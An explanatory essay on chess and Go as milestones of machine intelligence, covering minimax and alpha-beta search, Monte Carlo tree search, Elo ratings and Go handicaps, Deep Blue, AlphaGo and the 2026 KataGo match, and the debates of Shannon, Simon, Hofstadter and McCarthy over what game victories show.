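# Chess and Go as Milestones for Machine Intelligence: The 1968 Wager, Deep Blue and AlphaGo

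## How computers play chess and Go, and how playing strength is measured

Chess and Go are two-player board games that researchers have treated as tests of machine intelligence since about 1950. A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, and in 2016 another computer beat one of the strongest Go players in the world. What those victories showed about machines in general, and whether anyone predicted them, depends on how the programs choose their moves and what the numbers for playing strength mean.

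### Searching a game tree

Neither chess nor Go has dice or hidden cards, so with perfect play every position is either a win for one side or a draw. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that a machine could in principle work out which by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and reasoning backward. But assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves a side, he estimated that chess has about 10¹²⁰ sequences. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

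Shannon's practical scheme was to look only a few moves ahead and score each position where the search stops, using a rule called an evaluation function. Choosing a move by examining possible sequences of moves and replies is called game-tree search, and its basic procedure is minimax. Shannon illustrated it with a small tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine end positions. High scores favour White. The tree below has the same shape and row minima as Shannon's, but the other scores are arbitrary.

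| White's move | Black's reply 1 | Black's reply 2 | Black's reply 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +5 | +2 | −7 |
| C | +4 | −6 | +9 | −6 |

Black wants low scores, so Black will answer A with the reply worth +1, B with the one worth −7 and C with the one worth −6. The highest of these scores is +1, so White plays A. The +9 in the bottom row doesn't matter, because Black would never allow it. In a deeper tree, the program works back to the current position in the same way, taking the minimum at Black's turns and the maximum at White's.

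The program can skip some of this work without changing the move that minimax would choose. Suppose it reads the table row by row and finds that move A is worth +1. The first score in row B is −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or less there. B therefore cannot beat A, and the program skips the other two replies. This is called an alpha-beta cut-off. In row C, the program can skip the third reply after reaching −6, so it scores six positions in total instead of nine. The saving depends on the order of the rows, and a program that took them in the order B, C, A would have to score all nine positions.

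The scores come from chess knowledge. Shannon's sample evaluation function gives White 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts Black's total, worked out the same way. If White has a rook against Black's bishop, and also has one more weak pawn and four more legal moves than Black, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = +1.9, or nearly two pawns in White's favour. Later programs added many terms and tuned the weights by mass testing, but the piece values changed little. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives 3 to 3.5 pawns for a knight or bishop and 8.5 to 10 for a queen.

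A formula like this works only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is a queen ahead, and a program that stopped searching there would badly misjudge the position. Shannon therefore wanted the search to continue through captures and checks until the position settled.

### The cost of depth

If each position offers b possible moves, looking d turns ahead means scoring about b^d positions. Looking three moves ahead for each side means six turns, or roughly a billion positions at 30 possible moves per turn. Shannon estimated that a machine scoring one position per microsecond, a very optimistic speed in 1950, would need more than 16 minutes per move and still play weakly.

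If alpha-beta search tries the best moves first, it examines only about the square root of the number of positions in a full search. With 35 moves available each turn, a full search six turns deep covers 1.8 billion positions, while an ideal alpha-beta search covers about 43,000. Regan describes this as a drop from 30 or 40 choices per turn to about six. Growth is still exponential, so each further turn of lookahead takes about six times as much computing.

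Shannon saw two ways to use the computing time. A "type A" program examines every move to a fixed depth. A "type B" program picks out the forceful or promising moves and follows those further, which is closer to what people do. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in one session that Shannon cites, the master considered 44 positions. Shannon favoured selection and complained that even his improved program relied too much on "brute force", meaning searching very many positions with little selection among moves. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B programs were more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second.

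### Why Go needed a different method

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds its group, which removes the whole group from the board. The player with more territory and captures at the end wins. White receives a bonus called komi, commonly 7.5 points, because Black moves first.

In Go, the first player has 361 choices for the opening move, and the number falls as the board fills. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Sylvain Gelly and colleagues, 2012) gives a typical figure of about 200 choices per move in Go and 37 in chess. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) uses 250 and 35. With the 2016 figures, a full search six turns deep covers about 240 trillion positions in Go, over 100,000 times as many as in chess.

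Size only partly explains why Go was harder for computers, since nobody can search chess to the end either. Chess programs could stop early and rely on an estimated score, because an extra rook usually decides a game and a program can count rooks. Go has no equivalent measure. All stones are alike, a lead in territory on one side of the board often means a worse position elsewhere, and a stone from the opening may settle a fight hundreds of moves later. Gelly and colleagues reported that the best evaluation functions anyone had written for Go judged positions at a beginner's level. A minimax search using such scores looks far ahead but misjudges the positions it reaches.

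Monte Carlo tree search works without an evaluation function by playing games out. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) introduced it with Crazy Stone, a program for the small 9 × 9 board. The program scores a position by averaging the results of many partly random games that start from it. If White wins 60 of 100, the position is worth 0.60 to White. The search repeats four steps thousands of times. It descends the tree built so far, preferring moves with good averages but giving a bonus to moves it has seldom tried. At the edge of the tree, it finishes the game with quick random moves. It then updates the win counts of every position it passed through and adds one new position to the tree. Most of the effort goes to moves that have done well, while the bonus keeps a good move from being dropped after a few unlucky games. Within about five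 years, the method raised programs from weak to strong amateur level on the full board. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that won in 2016, kept the tree search and added neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions.

### Elo ratings and chess titles

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for the United States federation and which FIDE, the international chess federation, later adopted. The gap between two ratings predicts the average score between the players. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) has the formula in this form, where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's:

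Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If a player is rated 200 points above the opponent, −D/400 is −0.5, 10 to that power is 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. A win counts 1 and a draw ½, so 76 points could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Because the formula does not distinguish between these results, an expected score is not quite a probability of winning.

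After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a factor. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) set this factor at 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. A player rated 2600 who plays one rated 2400 gains 2.4 points for a win and drops 7.6 for a loss.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If a program has played only other programs, its rating cannot be compared directly with a human's. Even among humans, ratings have at times predicted results less accurately. FIDE found that results no longer matched its table of expected scores and corrected the ratings in March 2024. According to US Chess (2024), every rating below 2000 was raised by 40% of its distance from 2000, so a rating of 1500 became 1700. Club-level ratings from before and after that date are therefore not comparable.

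The titles require higher ratings, which the correction did not directly affect. FIDE's title regulations (2024) require a rating of 2400 for an International Master and 2500 for a grandmaster. Both titles normally also require "norms", which are tournament performances at a still higher level (2600 for a grandmaster) over at least 27 games in all. "Master" on its own is a looser term, and Regan gives 2200 as the colloquial threshold. Among world champions, Bobby Fischer peaked at 2785, Garry Kasparov at 2851 and Magnus Carlsen at 2882. The last column below applies the formula to an opponent rated 2850.

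| Level | Approximate rating | Expected score against 2850 |
|---|---|---|
| Club player | 1500 | under 0.001 |
| Master | 2200 | 0.02 |
| International Master | 2400 | 0.07 |
| Grandmaster | 2500 | 0.12 |
| World champion at peak | 2785–2882 | 0.41–0.55 |

The gap between the middle rows and the bottom one matters for the 1968 wager, in which David Levy, a Scottish player, bet that no program would beat him within ten years. Levy's international rating in 1971 was 2380. A program with exactly that rating would score about 6 points in 100 games against Kasparov at his best. Beating Levy was therefore a very different milestone from beating the world champion, where a milestone is a single achievement that people take as a sign of how far AI has come.

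American and international ratings also differ, and many early chess programs earned theirs in American tournaments. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) converts an international rating above 2000 by multiplying it by 1.02 and adding 20, so 2400 becomes 2468. At club level the conversion now lowers the rating, and an international 1500 becomes about 1277. Older rulebook formulas, quoted in the US Chess forum thread *Converting FIDE ratings to US Chess ratings*, simply added 50 or 100 points. A forecast that a program would reach "2400" by some year needs to name the scale, since a 100-point advantage raises a player's expected score from 50% to 64%.

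### Go ranks and handicap stones

Amateur Go players hold ranks instead. Beginners start at a high kyu number and work down to 1 kyu, then move up through 1 dan, 2 dan and so on. Professionals have a separate dan scale, with 9 dan at the top. The difference between two amateurs' ranks is the number of handicap stones that should make their game even. The weaker player puts these extra stones on the board before play begins, so a 1 dan gets three stones against a 4 dan. Silver and colleagues equated a difference of one amateur dan on a popular Go server with about 230 Elo points, or a 79% chance of winning for the stronger player.

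Handicaps are useful for measuring playing strength because games on equal terms stop being informative once one side wins nearly all of them. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 such games against other programs, which showed that it was much stronger but gave little indication of how much. When Silver and colleagues gave its opponents four handicap stones, AlphaGo's winning rate fell to 77% against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen but stayed at 99% against Pachi. These results showed differences in strength among the three opponents that the equal games had not.

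Handicap stones also made a contest possible in July 2026, when Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the top-ranked human player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in each game. The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued the stones at about 17 points. The news site Guancha, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), put Shin's lead at the start of the last game at 18½ points and his chance of winning at 99%. That percentage must assume that both sides play equally well from then on, which hardly anyone expected. Before the match, observers thought a single win for Shin would be a success, and KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly with the same handicap. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, which makes it sound as if humans have retaken the lead.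 Given the handicap, the result suggests that the best human is now within about two stones of a leading program under that match's time limits.

### Main dates

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1968 | David Levy bets the AI researcher John McCarthy that no program will beat him in a chess match within ten years |
| 1978 | Levy beats the program Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½ and wins the bet |
| 1989 | Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beats Levy 4–0 but loses 0–2 to Kasparov, the world champion |
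| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in even games |
| 2026 | Shin Jinseo, with two handicap stones, beats KataGo 2–1 |

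## The case that champion chess would show general intelligence

Many of the first AI researchers believed that a machine able to play championship chess would need general intelligence. The belief is older than the first working chess programs. The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence*, traces computer chess to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1946 gave chess as an example of what a "thinking" machine might do. Turing argued that a computer could easily play bad chess, but that playing well would take intelligence. He later wrote a chess program on paper, since no existing machine could run it. In 1950 he hoped that machines would one day compete with people in every purely intellectual field, and noted that many people favoured starting with chess. The alternative was to give a machine sense organs and teach it English, and Turing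 wanted researchers to try both.

Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The legal moves and the goal, checkmate, are exactly defined. The game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer, and people generally believe that playing it well requires thinking. He had no practical use for a chess machine, but he hoped the solution would act as a "wedge" for other problems, among them designing circuits, routing telephone calls, translating languages and orchestrating a melody. Like chess, these tasks require judgement and some trial and error, and their answers can be better or worse, not just right or wrong.

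Shannon's conclusion was more careful than those others soon drew. He wrote that if a machine played chess skilfully, people would have to either accept that machines can think or narrow what they mean by "thinking", but he did not say which they should do.

### The core of human intellect

In 1958 the American researchers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written a chess program, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence". They argued that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon kept this view after early programs disappointed. Ensmenger quotes the same words from a paper that Simon published with the psychologist William Chase in 1973.

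Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1983 account of this generation by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They described young researchers who were "explicit in their faith" that the essence of great chess was also the essence of intelligent behaviour. On this view, a few principles underlie all intelligence, and researchers could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had a similar idea in 1965, when he defended his use of expensive computer time by calling chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about heredity in general.

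Muehlhauser suggests that the belief that chess contains the core of intellect may partly explain the early optimism about AI as a whole. In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years and that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. If the belief about chess is correct, the two predictions are nearly equivalent.

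Chess also had a reputation that no other candidate could match. Newell and Simon, in *An Example of Human Chess Play*, attributed its favoured place among game-playing machines to its standing in the West as a pure contest of intellect. The philosopher van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, points out that the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* relies on that reputation when it shows how clever the computer HAL is by having it beat an astronaut at chess. He also describes the intuition behind the scene, that it would be surprising if a machine could beat the greatest player in history and still be fundamentally stupid.

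### The argument as premises

Reputation alone doesn't make an argument, but the researchers' reasons do fit together into one:

1. Expert chess players rely on general mechanisms of thought, which also serve them in other intellectual work.
2. There is no shortcut, meaning that no program can reach champion strength without those mechanisms.
3. So a program that reaches champion strength has those mechanisms.

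The claim about general mechanisms had decent evidence behind it. Simon and a co-author argued that chess masters solve problems by highly selective search, guided by rules of thumb, and that people exaggerate the masters' feats of memory and insight. Simon later described human thought as a large capacity for recognition combined with selective search. Neither is unique to chess. A doctor does something similar when he or she recognises a pattern of symptoms and then orders two tests out of a possible hundred.

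Feigenbaum and McCorduck objected that some brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else, and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. If chess used the core of the intellect, one would expect chess skill and general brilliance to go together more reliably. Simon's account allows the answer that the mechanisms are general but the knowledge they work on is not. Shannon credited the chess master with knowing hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, which are no help in medicine. The answer is reasonable, but it makes a champion program less valuable. A program built on these lines would have a general method of thinking but know only chess, so its builders would have to supply knowledge of each new subject before the program could work on that subject.

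The no-shortcut premise is much harder to support, because it covers every program anyone might ever write. In 1958 the best argument for it was the size of the game tree. Shannon thought a world champion could construct combinations 15 or 20 moves deep. Fifteen moves by each side, at 30 choices a turn, gives about 2 × 10⁴⁴ positions. Even an ideal alpha-beta search running at Deep Blue's speed would need more than two million years to search to that depth. Yet de Groot's chess master had considered only 44 positions. This suggested that the master could somehow see which moves mattered, and that a machine would need the same ability.

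This shows that nobody can play champion chess by searching everything. It leaves open how much a program must search, and whether it must choose what to search in the way that people do. Champion play doesn't require seeing 15 moves ahead in every line, or even in most. Shannon noted that people continually make simple and obvious blunders, while a machine is fast and never gets lazy or overconfident. A program that searches every line to a much shorter depth can exploit those blunders and avoid making its own, and in a long match that may be enough. Shannon also wrote that a program's strategy should suit the computer rather than copy human play, and should rely more on calculation than people do.

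The conclusion depends heavily on this premise, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that someone gives a new machine a 10% chance of having general mechanisms of thought, and thinks that a machine with them would beat the world champion 80% of the time. Let s be the chance that a machine without them would win. After a win, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the machine has them:

P(general mechanisms, given a win) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × s)

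If machines without general intelligence would win 1% of the time, a win raises the probability that the winner is generally intelligent from 10% to 90%. If they would win 40% of the time, it raises that probability only to 18%. These figures are made up, but in general, however likely a generally intelligent machine would be to win, a win is strong evidence of general intelligence only if other machines would hardly ever win.

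### How the shortcut appeared

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon and Newell were among several people who independently invented alpha-beta search, which made wide searches practical. By 1992 Simon no longer treated selective search as the only way to play well. Simon and Schaeffer (1992) wrote in *The game of chess* that a player with limited computing power could examine a few variations thoroughly or a great many briefly. Deep Blue took the second approach and could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes, some 800 million times as many as de Groot's master.

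Van Gelder defended a weaker version of the no-shortcut premise after Deep Blue's victory. He argued that speed alone could never have been enough, because the tree of possible moves grows too quickly, so Deep Blue also needed a great deal of chess knowledge, in rules of thumb, to decide which lines deserved attention. He concluded that the machine did have some intelligence, though only in chess. He is right that the knowledge mattered, but it came from a team of experts, including a grandmaster, who had spent years refining the program. Shannon had said that the chief weakness of the machine he proposed was that it could not learn from its mistakes, so only its programmers could improve it. If learning is part of what makes intelligence general, Deep Blue's developers did much of that learning for it.

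Even the world champion could mistake calculation for judgement. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov described the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, in which the machine offered him a pawn. He thought the offer was "a wonderful and extremely human move". Giving up the pawn damaged his position in ways that would matter only later, and he could see no forced way for Deep Blue to win it back, so he assumed that a computer would never play the move. A person would have needed a feel for the position to play it, but Kasparov later found out that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would recover the pawn.

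### Hofstadter's prediction and his change of mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stated the view most boldly in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book about minds, mathematics and music. It includes ten questions about AI with speculative answers, which he presented as personal opinions that might change. One question is whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone. Hofstadter answered no, explaining that there may be programs that can beat anyone at chess, but "they will not ...". He predicted that they would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. If invited to play, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

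Hofstadter allowed that a machine might beat the best chess players, but he predicted that it would be able to do more than play chess. People often shorten this to a prediction that computers would never beat the best players. His claim goes further than that of Newell, Shaw and Simon, who said only that a successful machine would contain the core of human intellect. His is also easier to test, because a single program that could beat everyone and do nothing else would refute it.

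Deep Blue was such a program, or very nearly. After the 1996 match, the computer scientist Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had "thoroughly disproved" the prediction. Deep Blue could not talk about poetry or answer elementary questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. Davis was a year early, because Kasparov won the 1996 match and did not lose one to Deep Blue until 1997.

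Hofstadter had already changed his mind. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report from February 1996, quotes him as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, and that Deep Blue's success meant only that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. So he still believed that people use general powers of thought to play chess, and had given up only the idea that a machine must use them too. Although Deep Blue lost the match after winning one game, Hofstadter said that a decade of progress in computer chess had persuaded him.

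Hofstadter chose one of the two responses Shannon had foreseen in 1950, which was to narrow the meaning of "thinking". *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to the arts, but he now ranked it below music and literature, which he said require a soul. Simon made the opposite choice in the same report. He admitted he had not foreseen that computers would draw level with people through brute force rather than selectivity. But he said that Deep Blue combined the two, as people do in different proportions, and he was willing to call the result thinking. He and Hofstadter agreed about how the machine had succeeded, so their remaining disagreement was largely about what "thinking" means.

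Davis thought that Hofstadter had been right about something deeper. Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the individual moves, working out where the program was weak, and steering the games toward those weaknesses. Davis expected that a later program might have no weaknesses he could exploit this way, but he held that a reasoner who can abstract like this is still far more adaptable than one who cannot. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that a program that wins at chess can abstract.

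### Why Go took over

Once chess no longer seemed to require general intelligence, people looked for another test. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster quoted in the same 1996 report, asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without triggering an audit. Go was the stronger candidate to replace chess. The Asia Society says that chess and Go share an intellectual status no other board game has, and that the best Go players have enjoyed high social standing. According to Stanford University's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*, Hofstadter also paired the two games, as one of the first topics in a series of public events he organised on whether computers were approaching human creativity.

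The weak premise also seemed more plausible for Go. John McCarthy, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, said that chess programs "rely on the limited effective branching of the chess move tree". Go's tree branches far more widely, and Go programs had no good evaluation function. Strong players talked about good and bad shape, or about the influence of a group of stones on the far side of the board, and often could not explain how they knew. Many people concluded that Go needed intuition and pattern judgement, which no amount of search could replace. They had more evidence than the chess optimists of 1958, because programmers had tried the method that worked in chess on Go and understood why it failed.

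Their argument was still open to the same objection, since the failure of one shortcut does not rule out others. Monte Carlo tree search was another shortcut, and it brought programs to the level of strong amateurs without any human-like sense of shape. But AlphaGo needed neural networks that had learned their judgement from examples to beat a top professional. The people who said that Go needed pattern judgement were therefore closer to the truth than those who had said that chess needed thought. However, AlphaGo's networks had learned only to judge patterns of Go stones, so the doubt moved to the other premise, that a champion's abilities are general.

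## The case that how a program plays matters more than whether it wins

Even if a champion program has no general intelligence, building it could teach researchers how some part of intelligence works. John McCarthy, who took the other side of Levy's bet, judged computer chess by this standard. He thought a good method of play mattered more than a good result, because other researchers could use the method on other problems.

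### Fruit flies and elephants

McCarthy took the comparison between chess and the fruit fly from Kronrod. He dated Kronrod's remark to 1965 in one place and "probably" 1966 in another. Either year is possible, because Kronrod challenged McCarthy to a match between their programs in 1965 and the match began late in 1966, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Alexander Kronrod*.

In his 1982 note *Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence*, McCarthy explained that geneticists study fruit flies because they are convenient, not because they want better flies. Better elephants would be more useful, but a thousand flies fit in a bottle and they breed in a week or so. Chess is similarly convenient because researchers can easily compare a program with people and have many test positions with known answers. Chess also uses only some of the mechanisms of intelligence, which McCarthy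 considered an advantage because AI had turned out to be so difficult that researchers needed to study the mechanisms separately. He therefore expected much less of a champion program than Newell, Shaw and Simon did, since they thought that chess contained the core of the intellect.

Donald Michie was a geneticist before he founded AI research at the University of Edinburgh. In a 1981 interview quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Artificial Intelligence*, he likened computer chess to Thomas Hunt Morgan's fly-breeding experiments, which had led decades later to genetic engineering. Valsala Narayanan's *Biology in machine intelligence* (2026) describes a 1977 letter in which Michie called his programs for chess endings "optimisable organisms".

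One of Michie's endgame problems produced probably the best example of chess as a laboratory. He asked the computer scientist Ross Quinlan for a program that could tell, from patterns on the board, whether a king and knight would lose to a king and rook within a fixed number of turns. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes the resulting method, ID3. It uses examples to build a series of questions that sorts new cases into classes, choosing at each step the question that removes the most uncertainty.

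Quinlan illustrated ID3 with the weather on 14 Saturday mornings, of which 9 suit some activity and 5 do not. The uncertainty at the start, in bits, is

−(9/14) log₂(9/14) − (5/14) log₂(5/14) = 0.940

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Knowing whether the morning is sunny, overcast or rainy removes 0.246 bits on average, and knowing the humidity removes 0.151. ID3 therefore splits the mornings by outlook first, then repeats the calculation within each group. The procedure is not specific to chess. Companies sold programs descended from it, and the engineering firm Westinghouse credited one with adding over $10 million a year to its revenue from nuclear fuel. ID3 had no part in beating a champion, but it proved useful outside chess, as Kronrod's comparison had suggested such work would.

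### What the tournament programs left out

A month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, McCarthy (1997) complained in *AI as Sport* that most of the field had put winning first. He imagined geneticists spending the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. They would have learned something, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, which he thought showed how little anyone understood about intelligence. He named three things human players do that programs would also need to do to solve problems harder than chess.

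One is forward pruning, the early selection of promising moves that Shannon called type B. Unlike alpha-beta search, it can miss the best move. With 40 moves available each turn, a full search six turns deep covers 4.1 billion positions. A program that keeps only the seven most promising moves covers about 118,000. But if it has a 95% chance of keeping the right move at each turn, it has only a 74% chance of keeping all six moves of the best line. Early programs sometimes threw away good moves, and they played better after programmers gave up forward pruning in about 1969. McCarthy pointed out that this worked only because chess has so few moves, and that in Go even a computer would have to prune.

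People also use the refutation of one move to reject similar moves. Suppose White threatens checkmate, and Black considers pushing a pawn on the far side of the board. Once Black sees that the push doesn't stop the mate, Black can skip the other pawn moves on that side, unless one of them opens a line for a defending piece. An early Soviet program used this method, but later programmers dropped it. They kept a simpler related method, the killer heuristic, in which the program stores the reply that refuted one move and tries it first against the next. *Computer chess* (van den Herik, 2018) traces this heuristic to a program of 1951. It makes each rejection quick, but the program still has to repeat it, and McCarthy wrote that programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times each.

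The third is partitioning, or splitting a position into parts. A player may study the king's side and the queen's side almost separately and then consider how they affect each other, while tournament programs treated the board as a whole. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32, as wide as four ordinary boards. He thought people would play almost as well as usual, but programs could not search deeply. Suppose each quarter of the wide board offers 40 moves, or 160 in all. Searching the whole board six turns deep covers about 17 trillion positions, while searching the quarters separately covers about 16 billion in total, roughly a thousand times fewer. The separate searches would miss a bishop that crosses from one quarter to another, so the player must also work out how the quarters interact. McCarthy said nobody yet knew how to make a computer do this well.

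McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, had already given an example from ordinary chess. In an endgame position from a 1974 thesis by Hans Berliner, White's king must walk around a chain of pawns to capture one of them. Black's king cannot interfere, because it must stay on one of eight squares to stop a white pawn from becoming a queen. A person sees that it hardly matters which of the eight it is on, and so treats most of the walk as a single step. Starting the white king farther away would lengthen the plan from 10 moves to 14 without making it harder to find. Berliner had used the position to show that programs needed an overall plan. But when McCarthy asked entrants in the 1989 world computer championship to try it, every program solved it by brute force within 20 seconds. The programmers could reasonably ask why they needed plans. McCarthy answered that other problems would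 be too big for brute force, and that chess was a convenient place to learn how to manage without it.

### What the builders said

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who worked on chess programs. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) presents position statements for a panel at a leading AI conference. In it, Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta called most work at the time "engineering, not science". He argued that because faster programs won more games, programmers would spend their time making one component 10% faster instead of starting a long project on programs that learn. He also complained that nobody understood how errors arise when search and chess knowledge interact, and that nobody was building tools for writing that knowledge down.

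The panel also made a good case for the work. Schaeffer credited chess with showing how far simple search can go, and with developing iterative deepening, a technique useful for many other search problems. A program using it searches one turn ahead, then two, then three, and uses each pass to decide which moves to try first in the next. Tony Marsland, also of Alberta, argued that 20 years of computer championships had served as a long series of experiments that clearly showed which methods worked. He wanted researchers in translation and language understanding to compare their programs in the same way. Shared tests have since become routine across AI, so the chess programmers were ahead of their critics on this point.

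Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought, reported that strong chess players had revised the machine's evaluation function several times without much improvement, and that some of their changes had made it worse. He suggested that people should tell the machine which features matter, such as isolated pawns, and let statistics from high-quality games set most of the weights. This lesson about method came from an attempt to build a winning machine, so engineering for tournaments and research into intelligence were not as separate as McCarthy's comparison implies.

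Robert Levinson, who chaired the panel, presented an experiment closer to what McCarthy wanted. His program Morph looked only one turn ahead and learned patterns from its own games, without being told what the pieces were worth. After three months he could report no more than encouraging signs.

Anthony Cozzie, who wrote a chess program, later rejected the fruit-fly complaint. In a forum post quoted in *Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that a human player's brain matches the position against several hundred thousand remembered ones, which takes far more computing than a chess program does. He added that people who raced flies did not stop anyone else from studying their own. Cozzie was right that counting only the positions a person consciously considers leaves out most of the brain's work, so McCarthy's "millions of times" is less secure than it sounds. But even if the brain does more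 computing than Deep Blue did, that would not explain how it chooses which moves to consider, which is what McCarthy wanted to learn.

### Whether chess steered the field

Ensmenger disagrees with Cozzie's claim that the races did no harm. He argues that the choice of chess shaped AI as the choice of the fruit fly shaped genetics. Flies suited the study of how traits pass between generations, so that work flourished while biologists neglected embryology. Minimax was similarly well suited to chess. It was simple enough for the 1976 program Microchess to fit into 1,024 bytes of memory, and faster computers made minimax programs stronger. Programmers could also adjust the evaluation function without breaking anything else. Tournaments rewarded these steady gains, and from 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Programs that chose moves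 more as people do rarely won, and programmers almost stopped writing them.

This is convincing as a history of computer chess, though tournaments were not the only cause. Selective programs were already losing several years before regular computer championships began, because nobody knew how to make them select moves well. In the match of 1966–67, McCarthy's program considered only plausible moves, while the Soviet program from Kronrod's institute examined every move. Van den Herik reports that the Soviet program won 3–1. He also says that the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik tried to program a grandmaster's way of thinking, but that this did little for playing strength.

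The evidence that chess steered AI as a whole is weaker. The 1991 panel complained that most AI researchers did not appreciate chess, and funders were often embarrassed by it. McCarthy recalled that a manager at DARPA, the American military research agency, accepted that a student's work on chess positions was worthwhile but asked the student not to acknowledge the agency's support. According to BookOfProofs' *Kronrod, Alexander*, Kronrod's institute dismissed him in 1968 after physicists complained that he was using up computer time "playing games", with a Communist Party reprimand as the excuse. If much of the field looked down on chess, chess probably did not determine its direction.

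### Saying in advance which methods count

McCarthy's view, which he held before the match, explains why researchers could learn so little from Deep Blue's victory. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) thought it plausible that known techniques and faster hardware would beat the world champion within ten years, but he expected such a win to teach little about intelligence. Deep Blue beat the champion eight years later.

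A win that would matter by McCarthy's standard is harder to forecast, because the resolution terms, the conditions that decide whether a forecast came true, would have to specify which methods count. A list of human mechanisms is a poor basis for those terms. In 1989 McCarthy said that people consider a chess position as a whole and that only Go requires splitting it up, but by 1997 he was listing partitioning among the features of human chess. He also added a footnote to *AI as Sport* after learning that Deep Blue did some forward pruning deep in its search tree. A forecaster who had made forward pruning the test would have had to decide whether that amount was enough.

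Judging a program by how it plays would have been even harder in Go than in chess. McCarthy called partitioning "absolutely necessary" for Go, yet AlphaGo won without any procedure for dividing the board. Van den Herik holds that the real difficulty in Go was evaluating positions. AlphaGo's networks may have learned to treat parts of the board separately, but nobody in 1997 had proposed a test that could show whether a program did this.

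Limits on computing are easier to check. In 1989 McCarthy suggested contests in which programs would solve a position while examining as few other positions as possible, and in 1997 he suggested tournaments with one second per move on identical personal computers. Since 2010 the International Computer Games Association has held a championship on uniform hardware, which makes the competition equal but doesn't force programs to search less. A cap on positions would favour AlphaZero, DeepMind's program of 2017, more than a cap on total computing would, because it examined far fewer positions than its conventional rival but did much more computing on each. A one-second limit allows more computing as computers get faster, so a forecast covering decades would need to fix the number of operations instead.

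David Wilkins, another member of the 1991 panel, proposed a test in which programs would get the rules of an unfamiliar game at the start of the match, perhaps one played with chess pieces that move in new ways. Nobody could tune an evaluation function beforehand, so the programs would have to work out for themselves what makes a position good. A forecaster could ask which program won without having to judge its methods. But an unfamiliar game has no human champion, so the organisers would have to find people to play it and decide how long they could practise.

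## The case that a game victory shows only a narrow skill

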